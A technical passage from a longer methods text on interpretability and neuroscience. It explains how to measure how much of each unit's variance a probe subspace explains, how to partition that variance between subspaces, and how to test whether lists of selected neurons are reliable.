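Extra probe outputs do little harm to decoding but raise every unit's score. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 units per layer. The model had read descriptions of structures such as family trees and metro maps, and the probes recovered which entities were related and how. The default probe had 512 outputs, but about 32 were enough for most of the performance. For the order of mathematical variables, the scores for relation type peaked at two outputs.

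In white activations, 512 outputs explain 12.5% of each unit's variance on average, and 32 explain 0.8%. Most of a unit's score in the larger subspace could therefore come from directions that the probe hardly needs. These directions can have such small weights that they barely affect decoding, but the orthonormal basis in step 1 gives every direction length one, so their small weights no longer limit their influence. It is safer to refit the probe with fewer outputs first and keep the smallest number that decodes about as well as the full set.

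### Units that respond non-linearly

A linear regression underrates units whose response to the subspace activity is nonlinear. Suppose an output z has a standard normal distribution, and a unit equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output completely determines the unit's value, but the regression's R² is only 0.73. If the unit instead equals z − 2 when z exceeds 2 and zero otherwise, the R² falls to 0.09.

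Such units are common in the feed-forward layers of language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds to find neurons that activate on the same inputs in each. In one of the medium-sized models, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the threshold. These neurons were usually inactive but occasionally activated very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a specific feature. A ranking by linear R² would tend to place them below neurons that respond weakly all the time.

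Periodic responses are even harder to detect. If a unit's response is cos(2πa/10) for whole numbers a from 0 to 99, a determines the response exactly, but a linear regression on a explains less than 0.1% of its variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found neurons of this kind in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. While the model computed a + b, the inputs to its neurons rose and fell with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100.

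They fitted the input of each of the 4,587 most influential neurons as a sum of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. They then ran the model with the fitted values in place of the real ones and all other neurons fixed at their averages. This gave about 75% of the performance that the same neurons achieved with their real values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also fits sine waves to single neurons in small networks trained on arithmetic and scores the fits by R².

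One remedy is to add squares, thresholds or sine waves of the outputs to the regression in step 3. The extra predictors also raise the automatic share, so the baselines need them too. Another remedy is to fit a probe with separate outputs for the periodic terms, which makes the neurons' inputs linear in Z again.

### Published studies that come close

Some studies relate subspaces to other variables without modelling individual units. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) predicts the coordinates of a subspace from labelled quantities. In a linear regression task, a single quantity that combines the current input with an estimate of the task reached an R² of about 0.83 at layer 12. Predicting the units from the subspace would require only the regression in step 3. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*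 (2026) relates a small subspace of a language model to the brain activity of people listening to speech, with brain recordings in place of the units.

Other studies also analyze each unit separately, but use labels as the predictors. *Universal Neurons* ran several hundred automatic tests on each neuron, using yes-or-no labels such as whether the token contains a digit or is a plural. The score for each label is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains, which is the R² of an OLS regression on the label. The tests found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms throughout the network. They also found many near-duplicate neurons for single words, the kind of redundancy that makes probe weights unreliable.

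In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) predict a neuron's response in a vision network from several concepts at once, for instance as a weighted sum of "dog" and "pet". The concept values come from human labels or from a model that matches images to text. They use sparse regression to select candidate concepts, then add them one by one, up to ten, as long as the fit improves enough. They use 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

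They modeled the whole range of activations because weaker activations also matter. They set neurons in ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured the effect on each image. Of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An R² over all inputs reflects both roles, whereas a list of top images would show only the first.

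Oikarinen and Weng scored each explanation by its correlation with the neuron on the test images. Fixing the neuron at its mean damages the network, and they also measured how much of that damage they avoided by using the predicted activations instead. The second score matters because a prediction can capture much of a neuron's variance and still miss the part that affects the output.

### Encoding models for whole layers

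Shen and colleagues worked with entire layers. They used about 230,000 pairs of features and activations for the speech model wav2vec2 and about 180,000 for BERT, and held out a fifth for testing. The predictors included 25 acoustic measurements, probabilities of speech sounds, the speaker's identity, syntactic labels, and word vectors with 100 numbers each.

In the original wav2vec2, dropping the acoustic or the phonetic features reduced the explained variance more than dropping speaker identity, even though a decoder recovers the speaker very accurately. The mismatch between decoding accuracy and explained variance was greater in a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its top four layers, all the features together explained nearly all the variance, but without speaker identity they explained almost none. A decoder could still recover speech sounds from those layers with reasonable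 accuracy. In BERT, word vectors contributed more than syntactic labels, but the labels still explained some variance that the word vectors did not.

Shuffling a set of features instead of dropping it gave nearly the same results, so the differences did not come merely from having fewer predictors. However, the size of a set did affect its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors for wav2vec2 from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept on average 57% of their contribution, and at 10 numbers they kept 29%. Comparing the contributions of a large and a small set is therefore difficult in the same way as comparing probe subspaces of different rank.

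In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) ran a similar regression where they knew every variable behind the data. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 32-token sequences, which a fixed set of rules generates from the top of a tree down. The tree has 63 nodes, including the tokens, and each node takes one of 32 values. For every layer and position, they used OLS to predict the activation from all 63 nodes together and measured how much of its variance each node explained.

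In layer 3, a probe could decode one of the higher nodes almost perfectly, with an R² near 1, even though that node explained at most about 10% of the activation's variance. The probe could do this because the node occupied its own directions. Most or all units can therefore have low scores even when a probe is very accurate.

Their controls are also useful for this procedure. The first two positions have only 32 and 256 possible beginnings, fewer than the 768 units, so a probe can read any function of them even from an untrained layer. To rule out sampling noise, Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted the regression on about 262,000 sequences and evaluated it on others. With that many sequences, a node with no real effect would appear to explain about 0.01% of the residual variance. They reported a value only if it changed by less than a factor of two when they quadrupled the sample, since pure noise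 would have fallen by a factor of four.

The joint regression also separates a node's contribution from those of its relatives. Probes for a parent in the tree reached an R² of 11% to 23% wherever the activations encoded its children, but the joint regression gives a parent a coefficient of zero if it adds nothing beyond its children. When a unit is regressed on a single probe subspace, its R² can be high just because that subspace is correlated with another one.

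## Dividing a unit's explained variance between several subspaces

A structural probe's subspace partly reflects how close words are to each other, so a unit that the subspace predicts may respond only to closeness. Finding out whether the unit is related to syntax itself requires putting separate subspaces for syntax and closeness into the same encoding model and measuring how much explained variance each adds.

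Suppose that s and d in the running example are no longer independent but correlate at 0.5. Since s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. Suppose also that one probe recovers s exactly and another recovers d exactly. Unit 2 is d alone, but the output of the probe for s now explains 0.5² = 0.25 of the unit's variance.

### Unique and shared parts

Variance partitioning compares a model that includes both subspaces, A and B, with models that leave one of them out:

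unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

The three parts add up to R²(A, B). Unit 1 equals s + d, so its variance is 1 + 4 + 2 × 1 = 7. Its covariance with s is 1 + 1 = 2, so s explains 2²/(7 × 1) = 0.571 of the unit's variance. Its covariance with d is 1 + 4 = 5, so d explains 5²/(7 × 4) = 0.893.

| | Unit 1 (s + d) | Unit 2 (d) |
|---|---|---|
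| R² from s | 0.571 | 0.25 |
| R² from d | 0.893 | 1 |
| R² from both | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to s | 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Unique to d | 1 − 0.571 = 0.429 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Shared | 0.571 + 0.893 − 1 = 0.464 | 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.25 |

The zero for unit 2 is correct, because s adds nothing once the model includes d. For unit 1, almost half of the variance could be attributed to either property, and no amount of similar text would settle which.

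Shared parts of this size are common. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used features from a language model and a speech model to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. With linear regression, the mean squared correlation was 3.66% for the language features, 2.77% for the speech features and 4.10% for both together. Subtracting these averages gives 1.33 percentage points unique to language, 0.44 unique to speech and 2.33 shared. The language features therefore account for 84% of what the speech features explain.

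With three subspaces there are seven parts. The part unique to A is R²(A, B, C) − R²(B, C), as one would expect. The part that A and B share with each other but not with C is

R²(A, C) + R²(B, C) − R²(C) − R²(A, B, C),

and the part common to all three is

R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A, B) − R²(A, C) − R²(B, C) + R²(A, B, C).

Each added subspace roughly doubles the number of parts, and five subspaces have 31. Many studies therefore report only the unique parts and call the remainder shared. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They sorted features from GPT-2 XL into five groups and used them to predict the brain activity of eight people listening to stories. All the features together had an R² of 0.092. The unique parts were 0.048 for semantic features, 0.011 for syntactic features, and 0.007 for the other three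 groups combined, which leaves 0.026 as shared.

A subspace's unique part can be too large if the competing subspace captures its own property imperfectly. Suppose the probe for d outputs d plus independent noise of the same variance. This output explains half of unit 2's variance. Adding s raises the R² to 0.571, so s now has a unique part of 0.071, even though the unit consists of d alone. This happens because s contains some information about d that the noisy probe missed. Using labels for the competing property instead of the probe's output, if they exist, avoids this problem.

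### Negative shared parts

The shared part can be negative, because it is a difference between R² values rather than a variance. Let s and d be independent again, and add a unit that equals s. Subspace A has the output s + d, and subspace B has the output d. A alone explains 0.2 of the new unit's variance and B alone explains none, but together they explain all of it, because (s + d) − d = s. The unique parts are 1 − 0 = 1 for A and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for B, and the shared part is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

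Subspace B gets a large unique part in a unit that has nothing to do with it. This is suppression again, with subspaces in place of units, because B removes the nuisance from A's output. The coefficients of the joint encoding model are 1 for A and −1 for B, the same as the probe weights at the start of the running example. Fitting several subspaces together again involves an inverse covariance matrix, this time of the outputs, which brings back all the difficulties of interpreting probe weights.

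A negative shared part is not always misleading. If s and d correlate at −0.5, then unit 1 has variance 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Its covariance with s is 1 − 1 = 0, because d falls by one on average when s rises by one. So s alone explains none of the unit's variance, d alone explains 0.75 of it, and both together explain all of it. The part unique to s is 0.25 and the shared part is −0.25. The unique part is correct to credit to s here, since the unit does contain s.

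For two subspaces with one output each, the general formula is

shared = ρ [2r_A r_B − ρ(r_A² + r_B²)] / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the outputs, and r_A and r_B are the unit's correlations with them. Uncorrelated outputs share nothing. The shared part is negative if the sign of ρ is opposite to that of r_A r_B, or if one output is much more weakly related to the unit than the other.

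Reporting each subspace's R² alone next to its unique part is a simple check for negative shared variance. With two subspaces, the shared part is negative exactly when the unique part is larger than the R² alone. With more than two, positive and negative parts can cancel within the remainder. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the separate R² values of the four non-semantic groups add up to 0.027, but subtracting the semantic group's unique part from the full model's R² leaves 0.044 for the four together. A model trained on only those four had a mean correlation of 0.189, which squares to 0.036. Either figure suggests that some groups explain more variance together than their separate R² values add up to, so the 0.026 labelled "shared" is probably a net figure that includes negative parts.

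### Assigning the shared part

Some methods divide the shared part between the subspaces instead of reporting it separately. One method is to orthogonalise B with respect to A by predicting B's activity from A's and keeping only the remainder. A then gets its full R² and B gets only its unique part, so the result depends on which subspace comes first. Shapley values average each subspace's contribution over all possible orders. With two subspaces, each gets its unique part plus half of the shared part.

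The table applies these methods to the example in which s and d correlate at 0.5.

| Method | Unit 1: s | Unit 1: d | Unit 2: s | Unit 2: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique parts only | 0.107 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Orthogonalised, s first | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Orthogonalised, d first | 0.107 | 0.893 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.339 | 0.661 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Putting d first gives the right answer for unit 2, but only someone who already knew that d was the source would choose that order. Putting one property first makes sense when it is a known nuisance, such as word position, and the aim is to credit syntax only with what position cannot explain. Shapley values treat the subspaces equally, but they assign s an eighth of unit 2's explained variance even though the unit does not contain s. They also do not remove suppression. In the example with a shared part of −0.8, the irrelevant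 subspace B still gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. In Guo and colleagues' study, semantic features had 65% of the explained variance by Shapley values and 52% by unique parts, so the choice changed the size of the main result but not its direction.

Orthogonalising the activity is different from making the directions perpendicular. In the original example with independent s and d, units 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions because each is a separate coordinate, but their activities, s + d and d, correlate at 0.89. Perpendicular subspaces have uncorrelated activity only in special cases, such as when the activations are white.

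Unique parts are the most cautious choice for a list of units, if one also reports the shared part and the R² of each subspace on its own.

### A separate penalty for each subspace

Ridge regression with one penalty for all predictors can make subspaces appear to share explained variance when they share none. Suppose subspace A has one output that explains a quarter of a unit's variance, and subspace B has 500 outputs that explain nothing. All the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and there are 1,000 inputs for fitting. Without a penalty, the noise in B's coefficients would add 500 × 0.75/1,000 = 0.375 to the squared error on new inputs, more than the 0.25 that A removes. The best single penalty shrinks all the coefficients to 40% of their OLS size, which leaves the joint model with a held-out R² of only 0.10.

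A reaches about 0.25 on its own, and B reaches zero. The partition therefore assigns a unique part of 0.10 to A, a unique part of −0.15 to B, and a shared part of 0.15 to both, although A and B have nothing in common.

Banded ridge regression fixes this by giving each subspace its own penalty. For unit j, it minimises

‖xⱼ − Z_A a − Z_B b‖² + λ_A‖a‖² + λ_B‖b‖².

Cross-validation can now choose a λ_B so large that b shrinks almost to zero, while a keeps nearly its full size. The joint R² rises to about 0.25, and the parts become 0.25, 0 and 0. Dividing each subspace's activity by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge with strength 1 gives the same predictions, so no special software is needed.

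The drawback of banded ridge is that it has to search over combinations of penalty strengths. With nine candidate strengths per subspace, there are 81 combinations for two subspaces and 729 for three, and the best combination can differ from unit to unit. Banded ridge also doesn't remove suppression. In the example with a shared part of −0.8, it would choose light penalties for both subspaces if there were enough data. When two subspaces overlap, it may penalise one heavily, so that the other accounts for the common variance. It is a better way to fit the models, but one still has to compare models with and without each subspace.

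Stacking is an alternative that fits a separate ridge model to each subspace and combines the predictions using one weight per model. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, used it on brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. One predictor was a video-generating model's representation of the watched video, and the other was the model's internal activity while it generated a continuation. Of the variance that any model could explain, the activity during generation uniquely explained a fraction of 0.222, the representation of the watched video uniquely explained −0.006, and the two shared 0.111.

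The unique part can be negative on held-out data, but not on the data used to fit OLS, where adding predictors cannot make the fit worse. The three figures add up to 0.327, less than the 0.333 that the continuation explains alone, so adding the watched video made the predictions slightly worse. The −0.006 is best read as no detectable contribution from the watched video. These figures are averages, and the areas differed: the shared part was larger than the part unique to the continuation in the primary visual cortex, but smaller in the other four areas.

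Stacking is less prone to suppression. In the example with a shared part of −0.8, subspace B predicts nothing by itself, so it adds nothing to the stacked prediction and its unique part is zero. For the same reason, stacking can miss real contributions. When s and d correlate at −0.5, s alone predicts nothing about unit 1, so stacking would give it a unique part of zero even though the unit contains s.

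### Subspaces of different sizes

Larger subspaces have an automatic advantage in their unique parts as well as in total R². In the extreme case where subspaces A and B together span the whole layer, the joint model explains every unit perfectly, so A's unique part is whatever B fails to predict.

One remedy is to reduce the larger set to the size of the smaller. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, which used representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict brain responses to pictures of 720 kinds of object. The competing predictor was a list of 66 numbers per object, derived from 4.1 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. They therefore reduced the language model's representation to 66 dimensions before comparing the two. The two predictors shared much of the explained variance,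 especially in higher visual areas. The language model uniquely explained a modest amount, while the human judgments uniquely explained more in early visual areas, which process simple features. Orthogonalising gave similar results.

Reducing the dimensions this way keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter for the brain. Xu and colleagues note that the language model's unique part is therefore a conservative estimate. For a probe subspace, it is better to refit the probe with fewer outputs, because refitting then determines which directions to keep.

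The other remedy is a random baseline of equal size. In the work of Guo and colleagues, semantic features made up 41% of the features in the layer and predicted brain activity with a mean correlation of 0.285. Random sets with the same number of features reached 0.198, and random sets with the same total variance reached 0.213. Squaring these correlations gives 0.081, 0.039 and 0.045, so the random sets explain about half as much as the semantic features. The rest is a real advantage of the semantic features. Shapley values don't remove the effect of size, because a group with more features has more chances to predict a unit, which raises its Shapley value. Guo and colleagues argue that Shapley values are insensitive to the number of features in each group, but this is true only in the sense that each group counts once in the averaging.

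### Noise and thousands of tests

Unique parts are often small, and each is a difference between two noisy scores. Much of the noise cancels if both models use the same held-out inputs. For a unit with variance 1 and n independent held-out inputs, a true unique part u has a standard error of roughly

2√(u(1 − R²)/n),

where R² belongs to the joint model. With 2,000 inputs and an R² of 0.2, a unique part of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.004. Scoring the two models on separate sets of 2,000 inputs would raise that to about 0.02. A unique part of 0.001 has a standard error of 0.0013, so it would be lost in the noise even with the better design. These figures are optimistic for text, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and they leave out the noise in the fitted coefficients.

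With 4,096 units, a test at the 5% level would select about 205 even if no unit had a unique part. Dividing the 5% by the number of units prevents this, but a permutation test then needs more than 80,000 shuffles to reach the required p-value. Most studies instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected units. With 10,000 shuffles and a rate of 5%, at least nine units must reach the smallest possible p-value for that value to meet the selection threshold.

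A permutation test for A's unique part works better if it shuffles only the part of A's activity that B does not predict. Shuffling all of A's activity across inputs also destroys its correlation with B, which changes the problem. Moving whole documents at a time preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 permutations and controlled the false discovery rate over voxels, but they tested whether a representation predicts a voxel at all, which it can do even when its unique part is zero.

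Even a correct test against zero is easy to pass, because with enough inputs almost every unit will have some unique part. The shuffled-label baseline is more useful here too. It is the unique part recomputed with the shuffled probe's subspace in place of A, while B stays the same.

### Whether two properties use the same units

The partition gives every unit two unique parts, and their joint distribution shows whether two properties rely on separate units. A convenient summary is the index

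(unique to A − unique to B) / (unique to A + unique to B).

Suppose that in one layer, half of the units have a unique part of 0.19 for one property and 0.01 for the other, and the remaining units have the reverse. Every unit then has an index of 0.9 or −0.9. In a second layer, all units have 0.10 for both properties, so the index is always 0. Both layers average 0.10 for each property, so layer averages cannot distinguish them. When both parts are close to zero, noise alone can push the index to 1 or beyond, so it should be computed only for units that clearly exceed the baseline. If the subspaces differ in size, the index also shifts towards the larger one.

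Neuroscientists call a neuron mixed-selective if it responds to several variables, and recordings from monkeys contain many such neurons. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, recorded 226 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember where a target had appeared, ignore a distractor, and then look towards the remembered place. The remembered place and the eye movement therefore had identical labels on every trial, so neither regression nor demixed principal component analysis could separate the two variables.

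Tang and colleagues instead treated the average activity in the two delays, before and after the distractor, as two mixtures:

delay 1 = M + aP, delay 2 = bM + P.

M is activity for memory and P is activity for preparing the movement. The values of a and b were chosen to make M and P as independent as possible. This gave a = 0.12 and b = 0.65, and reduced the mutual information between M and P from 0.33 to 0.08 bits. The directions in M and P then defined two subspaces.

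To measure how much each neuron contributed to the memory and movement subspaces, the study projected a vector of length one along the neuron's axis onto each subspace and took the length of the projection. The two sets of lengths correlated at 0.68 across neurons, so neurons that contributed more to one subspace tended to contribute more to the other. Only 14 neurons (6%) counted as exclusive to one subspace.

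This length is a loading, equal to the unit's weight norm in an orthonormal basis. Its square equals the explained variance only if the activity is white. Tang and colleagues subtracted each neuron's baseline but do not describe rescaling the neurons to equal variance before finding the subspaces. If they did not, neurons with large changes in firing rate would load heavily on both subspaces whatever they encode, which could account for some of the 0.68. The 6% is weaker evidence for mixing than it seems, because a neuron counted as exclusive only if the ratio of its loadings was more than two standard deviations from the mean, and about 5% of a normal distribution lies that far out. The plot of one loading against the other is stronger evidence, because about nine in ten neurons lay well away from both axes.

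They also report that the memory and movement subspaces explained 14.6% and 10.3% of the whole population's variance in the first delay, and 5.8% and 8.1% in the second. These figures do not show how much of a single neuron's variance the memory subspace explains.

Two subspaces can share neurons and still keep their information separate. If memory raises the activity of two neurons together, while preparing a movement raises one and lowers the other, their directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, even though both neurons load equally on each. In the recordings, the subspaces were not quite perpendicular, and having both kinds of activity present reduced the separation between target locations, relative to the variation between trials, by 7.1%.

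In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about 929 neurons in five reward-related regions. Monkeys chose between two gambles, one shown on the left of a screen and one on the right. For each neuron, the researchers regressed the standardised firing rate on the offer's value, its side, and the product of the two. Adding the product's coefficient to the value coefficient gives the neuron's response to value on the left, and subtracting it gives the response on the right. These responses define a left-value direction and a right-value direction, each with one number per neuron.

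The directions were partly aligned in four regions, but in the posterior cingulate cortex their correlation was not significantly above zero. If separate groups of neurons handled left and right, the difference between a neuron's two responses should have a distribution with two peaks across neurons. A test for a second peak found none in any region (p > 0.9). This is evidence against two clearly separate groups, but not very strong evidence, because many neurons with weak responses to both sides would fill the gap between the peaks.

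Johnston and colleagues also calculate a "subspace contribution" for each neuron, which they describe as a percentage of variance. They compute it from the neuron's regression coefficient, relative to the total over all neurons, so it too is a loading. If value explained the same share of the variance in each of 100 neurons, every neuron would contribute 1% to the subspace, whether that share was 2% or 20%. The measure can show that a few neurons dominate a subspace, but not whether those neurons mainly encode value.

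The product term matters because a response can depend on a combination of properties. A model with this interaction best described 10% to 19% of the neurons, depending on the region. A linear partition can miss such units completely. If s and d are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, linear regression on s, d or both gives an R² of zero for a unit that equals s × d, even though s and d determine it exactly. Adding the products of the two subspaces' outputs to the joint model would let it explain this unit. But two subspaces with 32 outputs each have 1,024 such products, so the products need their own penalty.

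## Testing whether the listed units matter

A few tests can show that a list of units is unreliable, whether the list comes from probe weights, an encoding model or the difference between class means. They range from simple tests that need only recorded activations to more demanding ones that change the activations while the network runs.

### Producing the list twice

The simplest test is to refit with a new seed, a new sample of inputs or another penalty, and count the units that appear on both lists. Two random lists of m units from a layer of d units share m²/d units on average, so two random lists that each contain 1% of the layer have about 1% of their members in common. Many studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared units divided by the number of units on at least one list. For partly overlapping lists of equal length, this index is lower than the fraction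 of members they share. For example, two such lists with a Jaccard index of 0.5 share two thirds of their members.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025) reports such a test for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and used a t-test to list the 1% of residual-stream units whose absolute activation differed most between the two. Lists from two halves of the pairs shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The overlap fell to 1% when the researchers used only grammatical sentences and assigned the labels at random, so a few units with extreme activations can't explain the higher overlap.

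That method examines each unit separately, and rankings from probe weights can be much less stable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) refitted a logistic probe for true and false statements on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They expressed the probe's weights in the features of a sparse autoencoder and compared the 30 most heavily weighted features with and without a penalty. Their reported Jaccard indices imply that a light penalty left 23 of the 30 features on the list, a penalty ten times as strong left 18, and one a hundred times as strong left 4. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. They dropped this probe from their main analysis because the features it relied on depended on an arbitrary setting.

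Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, applied five diagnostics to "H-neurons", a small set of feed-forward neurons that an earlier paper had linked to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They trained an L1-penalised probe on the contributions of 348,160 neurons to separate the two groups, and listed the neurons with nonzero weights. The table gives the results for three of the diagnostics.

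| Questions | Neurons listed | Jaccard index between refits | Listed neurons also at the top under an L2 penalty | Listed neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unlisted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 0.47 | 10% | 7 of 10 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.69 | 25% | 8 of 8 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.45 | 0% | 4 of 4 |

As a rule of thumb, Cavus and colleagues treat a Jaccard index below 0.7, or an overlap with the L2 list below 50%, as a warning sign. All three lists fail both tests. Comparing penalties is also a harsh test, because the two penalties treat redundant units differently. The lists will therefore disagree wherever there is redundancy, even if every unit on both lists carries the property.

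Another of the five diagnostics compares lists from different datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Random lists of 10 and 8 neurons from 348,160 would share 0.0002 on average, so even one shared neuron would look highly significant. This makes the chance of sharing four at random, about 2 in 10¹⁷, less impressive than it sounds.

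Comparing the overlap with a ceiling is more informative. The ceiling is the overlap between two lists made in the same way for the same property. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, made this comparison for the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam generated prompts for 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, and then generated the whole set again with different surrounding code. Each list contains the 5% of feed-forward neurons that respond most strongly to an element in its proper role relative to the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. The two lists for the "for" loop, one from each set of prompts, shared 87% of their neurons. The lists for "for" as a loop and "for" inside a list comprehension shared only about 26%, which is five times chance but less than a third of the ceiling.

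Wilam also ran the prompts through a copy of the network with random weights. Pairs of lists from this untrained network typically shared 28% of their neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance. An overlap well above chance can therefore arise without any training.

The lists of neurons also depend on how a strong response is defined. Wilam standardised each neuron's response against its ordinary activity at similar positions in the code. Coarser definitions of "similar" produced lists that typically shared only 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 elements tested, depending on the definition used, changing the definition altered the list more than redrawing the prompts did.

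It also helps to compare the lists for different properties, because a unit that appears on all of them is not specific to any. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, one unit in Gemma was on the lists for 52 of the 67 phenomena. Lists for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while lists for agreement shared 6% to 8% with lists for other phenomena.

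A stable list can still be wrong. For example, an unpenalised probe ranks the near-copies first in every sample. The agreement study also found no significant relationship between how reproducible a list was and how much damage removing its units did.

### Substitutes that the list leaves out

For each listed unit, one can find the unlisted unit that correlates with it most strongly. Of the 22 H-neurons in the table, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with an unlisted unit. At 0.7, each unit predicts about half of the other's variance. Chance is unlikely to explain these correlations, because with 400 inputs and normally distributed activations, the largest of 348,160 chance correlations would be only about 0.23.

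Most neurons on the list therefore stand in for larger groups, and a slightly different sample might have selected other neurons from those groups. The probes' performance on new datasets fits this explanation. Cavus and colleagues measured it by the probability that a probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, where guessing gives 0.5. The NQ-Open probe scored 0.81 on BioASQ, although the lists for these two datasets share no neurons. Both probes seem to pick up a signal that many neurons carry.

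Pairwise correlations can miss substitutes. If a unit equals the sum of 100 independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, yet together they predict it perfectly. A more thorough test is to predict each listed unit from all the unlisted ones with ridge regression and measure the R² on held-out inputs. A unit with an R² close to 1 is replaceable for decoding. It may still carry the property, and the network may still use it, but there is little reason to single it out.

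### Decoding from top, bottom and random units

A common way to check a ranking is to train a new probe on only the highest-ranked units and compare it with probes trained on the lowest-ranked units and on random units. In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this test does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. The objection still applies to today's large language models.

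They studied 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT, and compared three rankings:

- Linear sorts the neurons by their weights in a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues.
- Gaussian adds one neuron at a time, always the one that most helps a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations.
- Probeless sorts the neurons by the difference between their class means and needs no classifier.

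They then tested each ranking, its reverse and a random order with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. In almost half of the combinations, top neurons did better than random ones and random ones did better than bottom ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear classifier did with its top neurons, and sometimes it was the other way round.

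Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorisation. When Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a fixed random label, the Gaussian classifier learned the labels relatively well. The linear classifier did better on small sets of neurons chosen by the Gaussian ranking than on sets chosen by its own weights, so the weights were not always the best guide even for that classifier. Researchers should therefore compare rankings using the same classifier, preferably one that produced none of them.

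Even then, the test may not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), another study from the BERT period, Arps, Samih and colleagues trained probes to find where phrases begin and end. Probes on 20% to 30% of RoBERTa's neurons were as accurate as a probe on all of them, and it made little difference whether those neurons were top-ranked, bottom-ranked or chosen at random. In a related task that used pairs of words, probes on random neurons sometimes did better than probes on top-ranked ones.

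Large subsets hide the differences because averaging over many units reduces the noise. Suppose each unit equals a signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance v. The average of m such units has noise variance v/m, so the best probe has an R² of m/(m + v). The table compares top units (v = 4) with bottom units (v = 19).

| Units in the probe | R² from top units | R² from bottom units |
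|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

Each top unit explains four times as much as each bottom unit, but with 1,000 units the two probes perform almost equally well. A fifth of RoBERTa's neurons is about 2,000.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for the same conclusion. The study trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from scrambled ones and tested them on a separate grammar benchmark. It used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of all neurons, pooled across layers, then compared new probes fitted to the selected neurons with probes fitted to 30 random sets of the same size. Probes on random sets worked reasonably well, but the selected neurons outperformed them by more as the sets became smaller. Even 0.01% of the neurons,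 or about ten, gave a useful probe. The test is therefore most informative for small sets, and researchers should report results for every size they test.

Arps and colleagues also trained probes on text after replacing up to two thirds of its words with others that fit the same grammatical context. The resulting nonsense keeps the syntax but loses the meaning. Its top neurons overlapped little with those from the original text, and Arps and colleagues took this as evidence that different neurons capture syntax and semantics. An unstable ranking would also produce little overlap, so this conclusion depends on how much two rankings from the original text overlap.

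### Decoding tests reward suppressors

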